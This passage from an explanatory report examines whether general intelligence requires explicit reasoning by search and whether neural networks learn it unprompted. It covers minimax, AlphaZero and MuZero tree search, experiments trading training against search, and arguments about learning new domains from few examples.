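# Explicit reasoning in AI systems: whether general intelligence needs it, and whether neural networks develop it by themselves

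## What counts as explicit reasoning, and how did the question arise?

A system reasons explicitly when it represents several options, predicts what each would lead to, and chooses by comparing the predictions. A chess program that plays out candidate moves before making one does this, and so does a person who pictures two routes to the station and takes the quicker. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a system could reach general intelligence without such a procedure. They also disagree about whether neural networks, the technology behind nearly all current AI, develop it in training when nobody has programmed it in. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. Networks might learn to weigh options on tasks where rules of thumb would have worked as well. Or general intelligence might need the procedure and ordinary training never produce it, in which case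 engineers would have to build it.

### Neural networks in outline

A neural network is a long calculation made of small, similar steps. In each step, a unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds the products. With weights of 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give 2×3 − 1×4 = 2, which the unit passes on. Inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, and a common type of unit replaces any negative result with zero. The number a unit passes on is called its activation. Large networks have billions of weights and arrange their units in layers, with each layer's activations forming the next layer's input. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

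A training program sets the network's weights. It starts from random values, runs the network on an example and measures how far the output is from the target output. In a method called gradient descent, it then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In reinforcement learning there is no target output, so the program instead makes actions that led to high reward more probable. In both cases, nobody wrote down the procedure that the network ends up following.

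Most large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) briefly describes how they compute. The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and marks its position. Every layer then applies attention, through which each position takes in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the result. A last step assigns a probability to every token that could come next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model makes a pass, adds one token to the text and repeats the process on the longer text. Each pass therefore goes through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model), but a longer answer takes more passes.

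### The definition and some test cases

The idea of choosing by internal trial predates AI systems. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arise. He thought machines could predict too, and one of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, which uses pulleys and levers to add up oscillations and give the height of the tide. Such prediction alone is not explicit reasoning, because the machine computes only one future and does not choose between alternatives.

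Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, needed a definition of planning that they could check inside a network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The last condition excludes a network whose forecasts are accurate but have no effect on what it does. They dropped an older requirement, that the agent have a separate, explicit world model (a component that predicts how a situation will change), because they accept any method of predicting consequences.

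Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, described a good test case in *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts. In it, a search through possible programs looks for one that plays tic-tac-toe well. Early on, the search finds a list of rules of thumb: take the centre if it is free, complete a line where you have two marks, and block a line where your opponent has two. After running longer, it finds minimax, a program that plays out every possible sequence of moves to the end, allows for the opponent's best replies, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result.

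Suppose the opponent opens in a corner. The rule-follower takes the centre because of its first rule. Minimax plays out all eight replies, finds that seven lose against good play and the centre draws, and also takes the centre. The move is the same, but only minimax represented options, predicted their results and compared them. Shah's three rules would lose some games, since a skilled opponent can make two threats at once, but a longer list would fix this. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that simple rules can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so watching the games may never reveal which kind of program is playing. They therefore treat internal search as a fact about a system's structure. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well without running any search for ways to do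 it.

The distinction between rules and search is less sharp than the two programs suggest. A programmer can write "complete a line where you have two marks" as a pattern to match, or have the computer try each free square and keep one that wins the game. The second version is explicit reasoning that looks one move ahead. Explicit reasoning therefore comes in degrees. A system may compare two options or thousands, and may follow each for one step or to the end of the game.

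A lookup table is the clearest example of a system that chooses without explicit reasoning. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions that can arise in play, and a table with the best move for each would never lose. Even if minimax had filled in every entry, the moves would have been compared when the table was built, and playing would involve only retrieval. Researchers speak of amortised computation when work done in training lets a network give in one step an answer that once took a search. For a trained network, the definition of explicit reasoning applies to what the network does when it chooses. Gradient descent does compare settings of the weights during training, and Cold Takes' *Supplement to Why AI alignment could be hard* introduces machine learning as a whole as a search over programs, but that search can produce a program that does no searching.

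The philosopher Ned Block used a table of this kind against behaviourism, the view that intelligence consists in behaving, or being able to behave, in certain ways. His machine stores every sensible conversation of a given length and answers by looking up a continuation. Block concludes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour and that its inner processes are irrelevant. They disagree about what "intelligent" means. Explicit reasoning is by definition a kind of process, so a table lacks it whichever of them is right. Whether something without explicit reasoning could be intelligent remains an open question.

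A person who recites a memorised proof that the square root of 2 is irrational considers no alternatives, even though every line follows from the one before. Changing the problem exposes this. The proof relies on the fact that if 2 divides a², it divides a. But 4 can divide a² without dividing a, so someone who recites the same lines with 4 in place of 2 will wrongly conclude that the square root of 4, which is 2, is irrational. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call this memorisation: near-exact reproduction that survives only small changes of wording. They reserve "reasoning" for a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the earlier steps found. That is somewhat broader than explicit reasoning, because a chain of such steps need not compare predicted outcomes. They add that this complicates testing language models, because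 a model that has seen three school-maths questions of some type may have to work through the fourth, whereas after ten thousand it may answer the next from familiarity, and the written answers could look alike.

### What "genuine" adds

People who write about AI often ask whether a system reasons "genuinely". Bush and colleagues use the word to ask whether an agent that appears to plan really does so or relies on complex learned heuristics. In this sense, reasoning is genuine if the options, predictions and comparison exist in the system and bring about its choice. This does not require consciousness, so minimax running on a pocket computer fully satisfies the definition.

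Explicit reasoning also doesn't have to resemble human thought. Although Block is interested in inner processing, he doesn't require it to work as ours does. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave just as we do, but whose psychological mechanisms differ from ours as one engineer's design differs from another's. He calls it "crude human chauvinism" to deny them intelligence for that reason. Likewise, a network that compares options should not be denied explicit reasoning just because it does so in an unfamiliar numerical form.

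Højer sets a stricter standard. On the definitions Højer collects, to reason is to think logically and systematically, and a language model is a function that assigns to each text a probability distribution over the next token. If such a function were logical, rewording a problem without changing its logic would alter the distribution by at most a small amount ε, and a conclusion that follows by a valid rule would receive a probability of at least 1 − δ, with δ small. Training on text guarantees neither property, and Højer concludes that "inference", in the statistical sense, is the better word for what these models do. This is a fair standard of reliability, but it doesn't settle whether a model reasons explicitly. Minimax is also a function from inputs to outputs, and describing it that way leaves out the search it performs. Consistency is a separate matter too, since a chess program that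 judges positions badly will blunder even though it compares options.

### Where the comparison takes place

Explicit reasoning can happen in three places in an AI system. The first is an outside program that uses the network as a component. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, examines lines of play with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of possible moves by repeated simulation. Engineers wrote that search into the program. The second place is written text. A language model can write down two approaches, work out where each leads and choose between them, reading its own words back as it goes. Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought. The third place is the network's activations, where it can compare approaches without written text or a separate search program.

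The evidence needed differs in each case. Anyone with the source code can confirm that AlphaZero searches. Researchers can read a chain of thought, but they still have to establish that the answer depended on it. Activations are rows of numbers, so finding options and forecasts in them takes experiments. Systems also mix the three. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one set of tests by ARC Prize in which a language model with access to a code interpreter wrote its own search programs for the games it had to play.

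### General intelligence on two definitions

Whether explicit reasoning is necessary depends on the goal, which is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes one from 1997 that centres on industrial and military operations. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, which runs benchmarks of learning in unfamiliar settings, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human.

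A network trained on millions of worked examples from every common occupation might outdo people at most paid work using stored skill alone, much as the table plays tic-tac-toe. It would then be AGI by OpenAI's definition, even if it never compared options. It would not be AGI by ARC Prize's definition if it needed another million examples to learn a trade that an apprentice picks up in a few months. On that definition, whether general intelligence needs explicit reasoning depends on whether a system can learn unfamiliar things quickly without simulating options, however many skills it has stored. The difference between the two definitions is limited, though, because much paid work involves cases that nobody has met before, and stored skill could be inadequate there too.

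### Four kinds of change

Forecasts that AI "needs something new" can mean different things. The least new is greater scale, which means more parameters, data and computation for the same design. A change of architecture alters the design, for instance by adding a separate memory or loops that pass activations through the same layers again. A change of training method can leave the design as it is. Højer describes how developers make reasoning models by training a language model on many examples of worked reasoning and then using reinforcement learning to encourage long chains of thought. The underlying network can remain an ordinary transformer.

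The harness is the program around the model, which passes it inputs, carries out its actions and determines what it keeps from one step to the next. It can greatly affect performance. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at its maximum effort setting on a set of unfamiliar games that came without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 98.6% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The model was the same in both runs, so the lower score was not due to a limit of the transformer.

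### 2019 and 2020

The modern dispute took shape before reasoning models existed. In June 2019 Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would produce a learned optimiser, a network that itself searches for options that score well on some internal objective. Two months later AI Impacts, a research group, asked several safety researchers whether current techniques could lead to AGI. One of them, Shah, guessed that AGI had about a 50% chance of arriving within two decades, and a 30 to 40% chance of arriving in that time through roughly current techniques. By these he meant deep learning with gradient descent and a great deal of computing power, perhaps with reinforcement learning and methods for learning to learn, and perhaps in new combinations. If AGI did arrive that way, he thought it was 60 to 70% likely to be a learned optimiser. Multiplying his guesses gives a chance of roughly 18 to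 28% that such techniques will produce AGI that searches internally by 2039. He conceded that he had no good reason to believe computing power would grow enough.

Adam Gleave, also a Berkeley doctoral student, was more sceptical. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, recorded the same month, he put the chance that small variants of current techniques would suffice for AGI at 10 to 20%, and he regarded this case as almost the same as needing only more computation. He pointed to unsolved problems with memory, transferring skills between tasks and the number of examples that networks needed. He went up to 40 or 50% on a looser reading, which required only that a typical researcher of 2019 could follow a thesis describing AGI without much trouble, and which allowed for abandoning gradient descent altogether. His numbers are not directly comparable with Shah's, because Shah's had a deadline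 and covered new combinations of methods, while Gleave's lower figure had no deadline and covered little beyond scale.

GPT-3 gave people a specific system to ask the question about. Steven Byrnes's *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020) asked whether a large enough transformer could become generally intelligent, and leaned towards no, with what Byrnes called very low confidence. He first made a claim about neural networks in general, but after readers objected he narrowed it to say that any particular architecture will perform some kinds of computation extremely inefficiently. He also allowed that joining a transformer to a tree search or an external memory might fill the gaps, which is a different proposal from making the transformer larger. One commenter said that GPT-3 could solve some problems it otherwise got wrong if the prompt led it to talk them through. In 2023 Byrnes added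 a note telling readers not to assume that he still agreed with all or even most of the post.

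## What does tree search add to a trained network?

A trained network can pick a move in a single forward pass. AlphaZero instead uses tree search, which runs the network hundreds of times on positions that could arise later in the game and compares the results to pick a move. Board games are a good place to measure what the search adds, because researchers can switch it off and let the same network play alone.

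### The four steps

AlphaZero grew out of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network with two outputs. The policy gives a probability for every possible move, and the value estimates who will win. The search uses both to grow a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a move. The tree starts with the current position alone, and each play-out normally adds one more:

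1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows branches, using the rule below, until it comes to a move that it has not yet tried.
2. Expansion: it adds the position after that move to the tree.
3. Evaluation: it runs the network once on the new position, which yields a value and a probability for each move available there.
4. Backing up: it retraces its path, adds one to the visit count of each move along the way, and works the new value into each move's average. The value changes sign between the two players' turns, since what is good for one is bad for the other.

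At each position in the tree, the selection rule takes the move *a* with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

P(a) is the prior probability, the probability the policy gives the move. N(a) is the number of play-outs through the move, and N is the total for all moves from that position. Q(a) is the average value those play-outs returned, or 0 if there were none. The factor c sets how much weight untested moves get. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), c grows slowly with N, from 1.25 at the start to about 1.29 after 800 play-outs. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N(a) rises.

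### Five play-outs by hand

Suppose a chess program has three moves, A, B and C, with prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and c stays at 1.25. The values in the last column are invented for the example.

| Play-out | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.13 | A | −0.7 |
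| 3 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.18 | B | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.22 | B | +0.4 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | B | +0.3 |

All the scores start at zero, and the example breaks the tie by choosing move A, which has the highest prior. A captures a pawn, and the network gives the resulting position +0.1. In the second play-out A scores 0.1 + 1.25 × 0.6 × √1 / 2 = 0.475, which is still the highest. The position after A is already in the tree, so the program moves on to the opponent's most likely reply. That reply wins a bishop. The network values the new position at −0.7, and A's average drops to −0.3. B now scores 1.25 × 0.3 × √2 / 1 = 0.53 against A's 0.05, so the program turns to B, whose results stay good over three play-outs.

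In a match, the program plays the move with the most visits, which here is B. The search has not ruled out A, because if B's average stayed at 0.3, A's bonus would keep growing until the program tried A again in the tenth play-out.

If the bishop really is lost, A is worth −0.7, and minimax would give it that value as soon as the search reached the reply. The average of −0.3 is a more cautious estimate. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argue in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that averaging suits a neural network because the network's evaluations contain errors. Averaging over many positions tends to cancel these errors, while minimax passes the largest ones up to the current position. As the search continues, more of the play-outs through A go to the opponent's best reply, so the average moves towards the minimax value.

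### Value networks, learned models and the name

Older Go programs had no network that could judge an unfinished position. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, the robotics researcher Eric Jang, who has rebuilt AlphaGo from scratch, explains why this was an obstacle. A Go board has 361 points and a game can last 300 moves, so a full tree would have something like 361³⁰⁰ branches. Programs instead sampled the tree at random, playing games to the end and averaging the wins and losses. Most random continuations are poor play, so the averages were noisy and took a lot of computation. Human players can often see who has won dozens of moves before the end, and a value network learns to make the same judgement.

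The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 evaluated positions with both a value network and fast play-outs to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero dropped the play-outs and used only its network's value estimate.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero still needed the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser and colleagues, learns a world model as a substitute. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a proposed move, and returns the next hidden state and any points scored. A third gives a policy and a value for each hidden state. The search runs as before, but through hidden states instead of real positions. In training, MuZero predicts five steps ahead, and the training program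 corrects its predictions of policy, value and points. A hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a record across 57 Atari video games.

People disagree about whether this is still "Monte Carlo" tree search. The term refers to estimation by random sampling, but the newer programs no longer play random games. Their selection rule is also deterministic, apart from noise added during training to encourage variety. In an online argument about MuZero, one side questioned whether its search should be called that, and the other said that this was a matter of semantics and that the search was at least a variant. DeepMind's papers still use the name. The definition of explicit reasoning does not mention randomness, so these programs meet it whatever their search is called.

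### Better moves and better lessons

The search improves the program's next move and also produces training data. In the example, the visits went 40% to A, 60% to B and none to C, while the network's own probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the policy closer to the visit shares and the value closer to the actual result of the game.

For each position, AlphaZero's training program minimises this quantity:

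loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's value, p(a) is its probability for a move and π(a) is that move's share of the visits. In the example, the middle term starts at −(0.4 log 0.6 + 0.6 log 0.3), or about 0.93. It would fall to its minimum of 0.67 if the policy matched the visit shares exactly. The next search would then start with B as the most probable move and could use its play-outs on subtler questions. DeepMind (2017) described the result as a program that becomes "its own teacher". The network guides the search, the search corrects the network, and the cycle repeats, starting from completely random play.

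A program could also learn from wins and losses alone, but a 300-move game ends in a single result, which gives little indication of which moves were responsible. The search provides a target at every move. Silver and colleagues say that the search's probabilities usually select much stronger moves than the raw network's do, so Dwarkesh Podcast's introduction to the Jang interview goes too far in calling the suggested move "strictly better" each time.

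### Playing with the search switched off

Researchers measure playing strength with Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. Its network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. For a gap of 2,130 points, the Elo formula implies odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search, although nobody can check such odds by playing games.

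A rating of 3,055 is still strong. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144 in the same tournament, with a full search running on 176 graphics processors. Under the Elo formula, it would beat AlphaGo Zero's bare network only about 63% of the time. A single forward pass of the later network was therefore nearly as good as the earlier network with search, though adding search still made the later network far stronger.

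Go may be an extreme case of how much search helps. When Schrittwieser and colleagues varied the number of play-outs in Atari games, MuZero's scores rose only slightly and levelled off at around 100 play-outs. The policy already played well without search, which they took as a sign that it had absorbed the benefits of search during training. In Go, MuZero kept improving even with about a hundred times the search time used in training. They suggest that search may help less in Atari because MuZero's learned model is less accurate there than in Go.

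### An exchange rate between training and search

How much training does it take to replace a given amount of search? Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and on the largest board had agents from different stages of training play with search trees of between 1 and 512 nodes. For every tenfold increase in training computation, an agent could do with about a fifteenth of the search computation and play equally well. Suppose an agent needs a tree of 225 nodes to reach some standard. With ten times the training it would need about 15, and with a hundred times it would need 1, which means no look-ahead at all. (This ignores any change in the size of the network.)

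The result surprised Jones, who had expected computation to be much more effective during play than during training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move only for the current position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in every position it might encounter. Training therefore takes more computation, but the network can use the result in every later game.

The exchange rate comes from a small game. After less than three hours of training on one graphics card, the best agents on the 9×9 board matched a program that plays perfectly. The minimum computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that continued, a 13×13 board would need about 2,400 times as much as a 9×9 board. In a larger game, a network might in principle be able to learn everything a search would find, but training it could still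 take too much computation.

The training computation in this comparison included a great deal of search, because every agent learned from games played with a 64-node search. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which studies similar agents in Connect Four and Pentago, explicitly counts search as part of training. Its formula for training computation multiplies the number of training steps by the play-outs per move, the computation needed for a forward pass and the number of new positions per step. Jones's agents could replace search during play with training, but that training also relied on search.

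### Where planning helps

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated these uses of search by testing restricted versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including two Atari games, three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9×9 board. The scores are medians across the tasks, on a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100.

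| Use of the full search | Score |
|---|---|
| None (one-step look-ahead for training targets) | 46.7 |
| Only to choose moves during training | 66.7 |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5 |
| Both of these, but not after training | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and to choose moves after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Searching afterwards added less than ten points at the median, but the effect varied widely between tasks. In the Atari game Hero, it made no difference. In 9×9 Go, MuZero won 72% of its games against a program of strong amateur standard with search and 40% without it. In Acrobot, a task that involves swinging a double pendulum upright, the score fell from 620 to 203 without search.

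Shallow search was often enough for training. Looking only two moves ahead produced reasonable policies even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees did better in both. Hamrick and colleagues infer that many popular test environments may not require much sophisticated reasoning, so results from them are limited evidence about tasks that do.

They also tested the common belief that planning helps a system cope with unfamiliar situations. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and then put them in new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 play-outs, but with more play-outs performance dropped sharply as the model's errors accumulated. Replacing the learned model with the game's true simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. Even then, performance levelled off far below that of an agent trained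 directly on the new kind of maze.

A perfect simulator removes every error about what will happen next, so the remaining weakness must lie elsewhere. The search still depends on the policy to suggest moves and on the value estimates to judge the positions it reaches, and the agent learned both in the old mazes. When Hamrick and colleagues substituted a search that ignored the policy and tried every move in turn, performance collapsed even with the true simulator, apparently because the value estimates were unreliable for moves the agent rarely made. These experiments count against the idea that adding search to a network is enough to make it general, but they tested only agents with fixed weights, which could not practise in the new mazes.

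### Grandmaster chess without a search tree

The most ambitious attempt to play without search is a chess transformer from Google DeepMind. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computation. They then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates.

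The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, close to AlphaZero's 95.6% with search. Memorization can't explain this score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The network's rating against other programs was much lower, at 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that ratings earned against people and against programs may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

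The transformer had some help from Stockfish in winning positions. When several moves all looked certain to win, it sometimes switched between plans without completing any, since it had no record of its earlier moves. The researchers therefore had Stockfish confirm that such positions were winning and choose among the top five moves.

By this report's definition, the transformer does use a little explicit reasoning. To choose a move, the program around it runs the network once for every legal move, compares the predicted chances of winning, and picks the move with the highest. Ruoss and colleagues also trained versions that named a move directly. In tests of a small model, these solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for the version that compared moves. But they had learned from far fewer data points, and the gap mostly disappeared when every version had the same amount of data. The one-move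 comparison therefore doesn't seem to account for much of the transformer's strength. These tests don't show whether a network of this kind looks further ahead within its own layers.

Search still made the other programs in the same tournament clearly stronger. AlphaZero's rating was 1,777 when it used its policy alone, 1,992 when it used its value network to compare single moves, and 2,470 with 400 play-outs. For Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas, the ratings were 2,292, 2,418 and 2,858. The large transformer was rated 2,299, and the version of Stockfish used to train it was rated 2,711. Larger models and more data both improved performance, but Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether further scale would close the remaining gap or whether closing it would require something new, such as a different architecture.

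### Search during play and search during training

People who think search is dispensable often cite Jones's exchange rate, and their critics cite AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 points. The two findings are compatible because enough training can replace all of the search during play in a small game, but even 29 million games of training did not replace it in full-sized Go.

Neither finding shows that a system could do without search altogether, because AlphaGo Zero's network, Jones's agents and the chess transformer all learned from numbers that a search had computed. Search therefore still contributed to their play through training. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a version of MuZero on Ms. Pacman without any search. It learned to play, but it improved more slowly than the normal version and ended with a much lower score. For some video games, then, search during training helps a lot but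 is not required.

All of these networks also trained on the game they later played. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of its three games, and the chess copy learned from 44 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 219,000. A network with as much practice as AlphaZero can store the results of comparisons for the kinds of position it is likely to encounter.

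Changing the rules of chess would show the difference between stored results and newly computed ones. Suppose stalemate, normally a draw, now counted as a win for the side that delivers it. The chess transformer has no input for the rules, so it would keep evaluating stalemates as draws until someone retrained it. AlphaZero's search applies the rules whenever it reaches the end of a game. If a programmer changed the line of code that scores stalemate, the search would immediately score every stalemate in its tree correctly. But as in the unfamiliar mazes, a correct simulator would fix only part of the problem. The value network would still misjudge positions ten moves from stalemate, and the policy would seldom suggest moves that led there.

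## Does learning a new domain from few examples require simulating options?

AlphaZero played tens of millions of games of chess against itself before its makers tested it. Someone who has just read the rules of an unfamiliar board game has had no practice at all, and usually plays sensibly anyway. Some researchers infer that any system able to do this must try out options internally. Their case comes down to an argument like this:

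1. A few examples can reveal the rules of a new domain, but not the right action in every situation.
2. A system finds a right action either by retrieving a stored answer or by working out consequences.
3. A truly new domain has no stored answers.
4. So the system must work out consequences when it acts, which means simulating options and comparing the results.

### A sliding puzzle

Suppose a player can push a block up, down, left or right on an icy board. The block slides until it hits an obstacle, and the player has to make it stop on a target square. The player can learn these rules from a few pushes. But if the shortest solution takes ten pushes, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of that length, and the first few pushes provide little information about which one works.

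If one rule changed so that the block stopped after at most three squares, a stored policy would need retraining, while a simulator would need only the new rule, as with the stalemate rule in chess. If the new solution also takes ten pushes, a program that checks 1,000 sequences a second will find it in under 18 minutes.

A person checking one sequence a second could need twelve days, so people must use a faster method to solve such puzzles. Many sequences lead to the same square, so a search that records where the block has already stopped needs to try at most four pushes from each square, or 400 on a board of 100 squares.

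In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on Atari games whose rules they had changed. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of a game. The tests used about thirty altered versions of 17 games, and most of these versions were easier than the originals. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a road, and in the altered version the cars stand still. Every type of agent did worse on the altered games overall, while people who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes coped far better. In Pong, agents had learned to follow the opponent's paddle, which normally moves with the ball, so they played worse when that paddle stopped moving.

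These agents used stored policies without searching, so the experiment shows how such policies fail but not that simulation would have prevented the failures. The people also had 15 minutes on each altered game and could learn as they played, while the agents' weights stayed fixed.

### Predicting is easier than choosing

Steven Byrnes gave the most developed reason for expecting simulation in his 2020 essay *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*. A forward model predicts what an action will lead to, while an inverse model starts from the desired result and gives the action. Byrnes argued that forward models are much simpler and therefore easier to learn. In the sliding puzzle, each of the 100 squares can be open or blocked, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) layouts. The same short forward model works for all of them, but an inverse model has to output a good first push for each layout.

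Byrnes's examples were proofs and microscopes. It is fairly easy to see what happens to an equation if you differentiate both sides, but much harder to look at a theorem and name the first step of its proof. It is also easier for an engineer to work out what a given arrangement of lenses and lasers will do than to name an arrangement that meets a specification. Byrnes thought the only practical way to learn an inverse model was probably to run a forward model many times and train on the results, which would mean that even stored answers come from earlier simulation. He compared this approach to AlphaZero.

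He also pointed out that a search gives better answers the longer it runs. Someone looking for a camouflaged animal in a picture may stare for a minute before suddenly seeing it. A system that only retrieves answers gains nothing from an extra minute. But this shows that harder problems need more computation, which doesn't always mean comparing options. Multiplying longer numbers by hand also takes longer, but it doesn't require comparing options.

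### Finding the rules and choosing the moves

The first comment under Byrnes's essay tried to strengthen his case by arguing that how well a system learns from few examples depends on how closely it approximates Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a starting probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted each observation. Suppose a hidden rule is equally likely to be "add 2" or "double". Both rules fit if 2 becomes 4, but only doubling fits if 3 then becomes 6. The commenter added that, for the problems at issue, approximating Bayesian reasoning requires models that generate predictions, or a good approximation to them.

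This is a good argument for comparing hypotheses about how the world works, but it doesn't follow that a system must compare actions. A system also doesn't always need to list the hypotheses to get the Bayesian answer. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at first. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1) / (n + 2), so three heads in four tosses give 4/6. A machine can calculate this just by counting and dividing, without listing the infinitely many hypotheses that the answer takes into account.

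François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles that ARC Prize uses, proposes that machines search for the rules explicitly. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes intelligence as efficiently extracting reusable abstractions from experience and recombining them to fit new situations. He prefers program synthesis, which searches through combinations of simple operations for a program that reproduces the examples. He contrasts this with training a neural network to sort lists, which takes a lot of data and still results in occasional mistakes.

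A small case shows why so few examples can be enough. Four operations on lists can be combined into 4³ = 64 three-step programs: sort into ascending order, reverse, double every number, and drop the first number. If the only example turns [3, 1, 2] into [6, 4, 2], three programs reproduce it. All three sort before they reverse, and they differ only in when they double. Because they give the same result on every list, one example is enough to identify the rule. Searching for the program is explicit reasoning, with programs as the options, but running the program on a new list involves no comparison.

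Searching for a program is hard because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With 100 operations, there are 10²⁰ possible ten-step programs. Chollet proposes training a neural network to suggest promising programs, much as a programmer considers only a few approaches. Better suggestions reduce the search, and a network that always suggested the right program first would eliminate it. Because the network learns from earlier problems, a new problem needs less search the more it resembles them.

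### Shah's deliberate process and Ruthenis's threshold

Rohin Shah reached a similar conclusion from the weakness of gradient descent. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that learning probably requires "some more deliberate active process than gradient descent", which he considered only a little less crude than evolution. Evolution produced very successful replicators in humans, who set goals and work out how to reach them instead of relying on a heuristic for every occasion. Shah expected gradient descent to similarly produce a network with its own way of learning, which could then learn from experience or by reading. The only plausible way he had seen for this to happen was through a learned optimiser.

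Shah's analogy supports the idea that fast learning needs a learning procedure inside the network. It leaves open whether that procedure has to search, since the coin-counting rule also learns from experience without searching.

Thane Ruthenis makes a stronger claim in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023): a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Ruthenis compares general intelligence to Turing completeness, the ability to run any program given enough time and memory, which a system also either has or lacks. He describes general intelligence as a "heuristics generator" that quickly works out how to act well in an unfamiliar environment. On this account, language models adapt only in ways that training has prepared them for. If a prompt defines the made-up variable vulpnftj as −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, a model answers 2, but Ruthenis sees this as inserting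 a value into a routine the model already has.

One commenter replied that even extremely simple systems are Turing complete, so if general intelligence has a threshold, the networks of 1995 might already have crossed it. The commenter also noted that people once thought logic, planning and strategic games needed a core of general intelligence, but engineers then automated them separately. The analogy also gives no reason to expect simulation in particular, because a Turing-complete machine can run a lookup table as easily as minimax.

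Ruthenis's claim is also hard to test. A model that fails at a new game seems to confirm it, but Ruthenis concedes that success wouldn't prove much, because the game might resemble games in the training data. Ruthenis's example of definitive proof is inventing a new field of science on the fly, and most humans would fail that test.

### Acting well without comparing options

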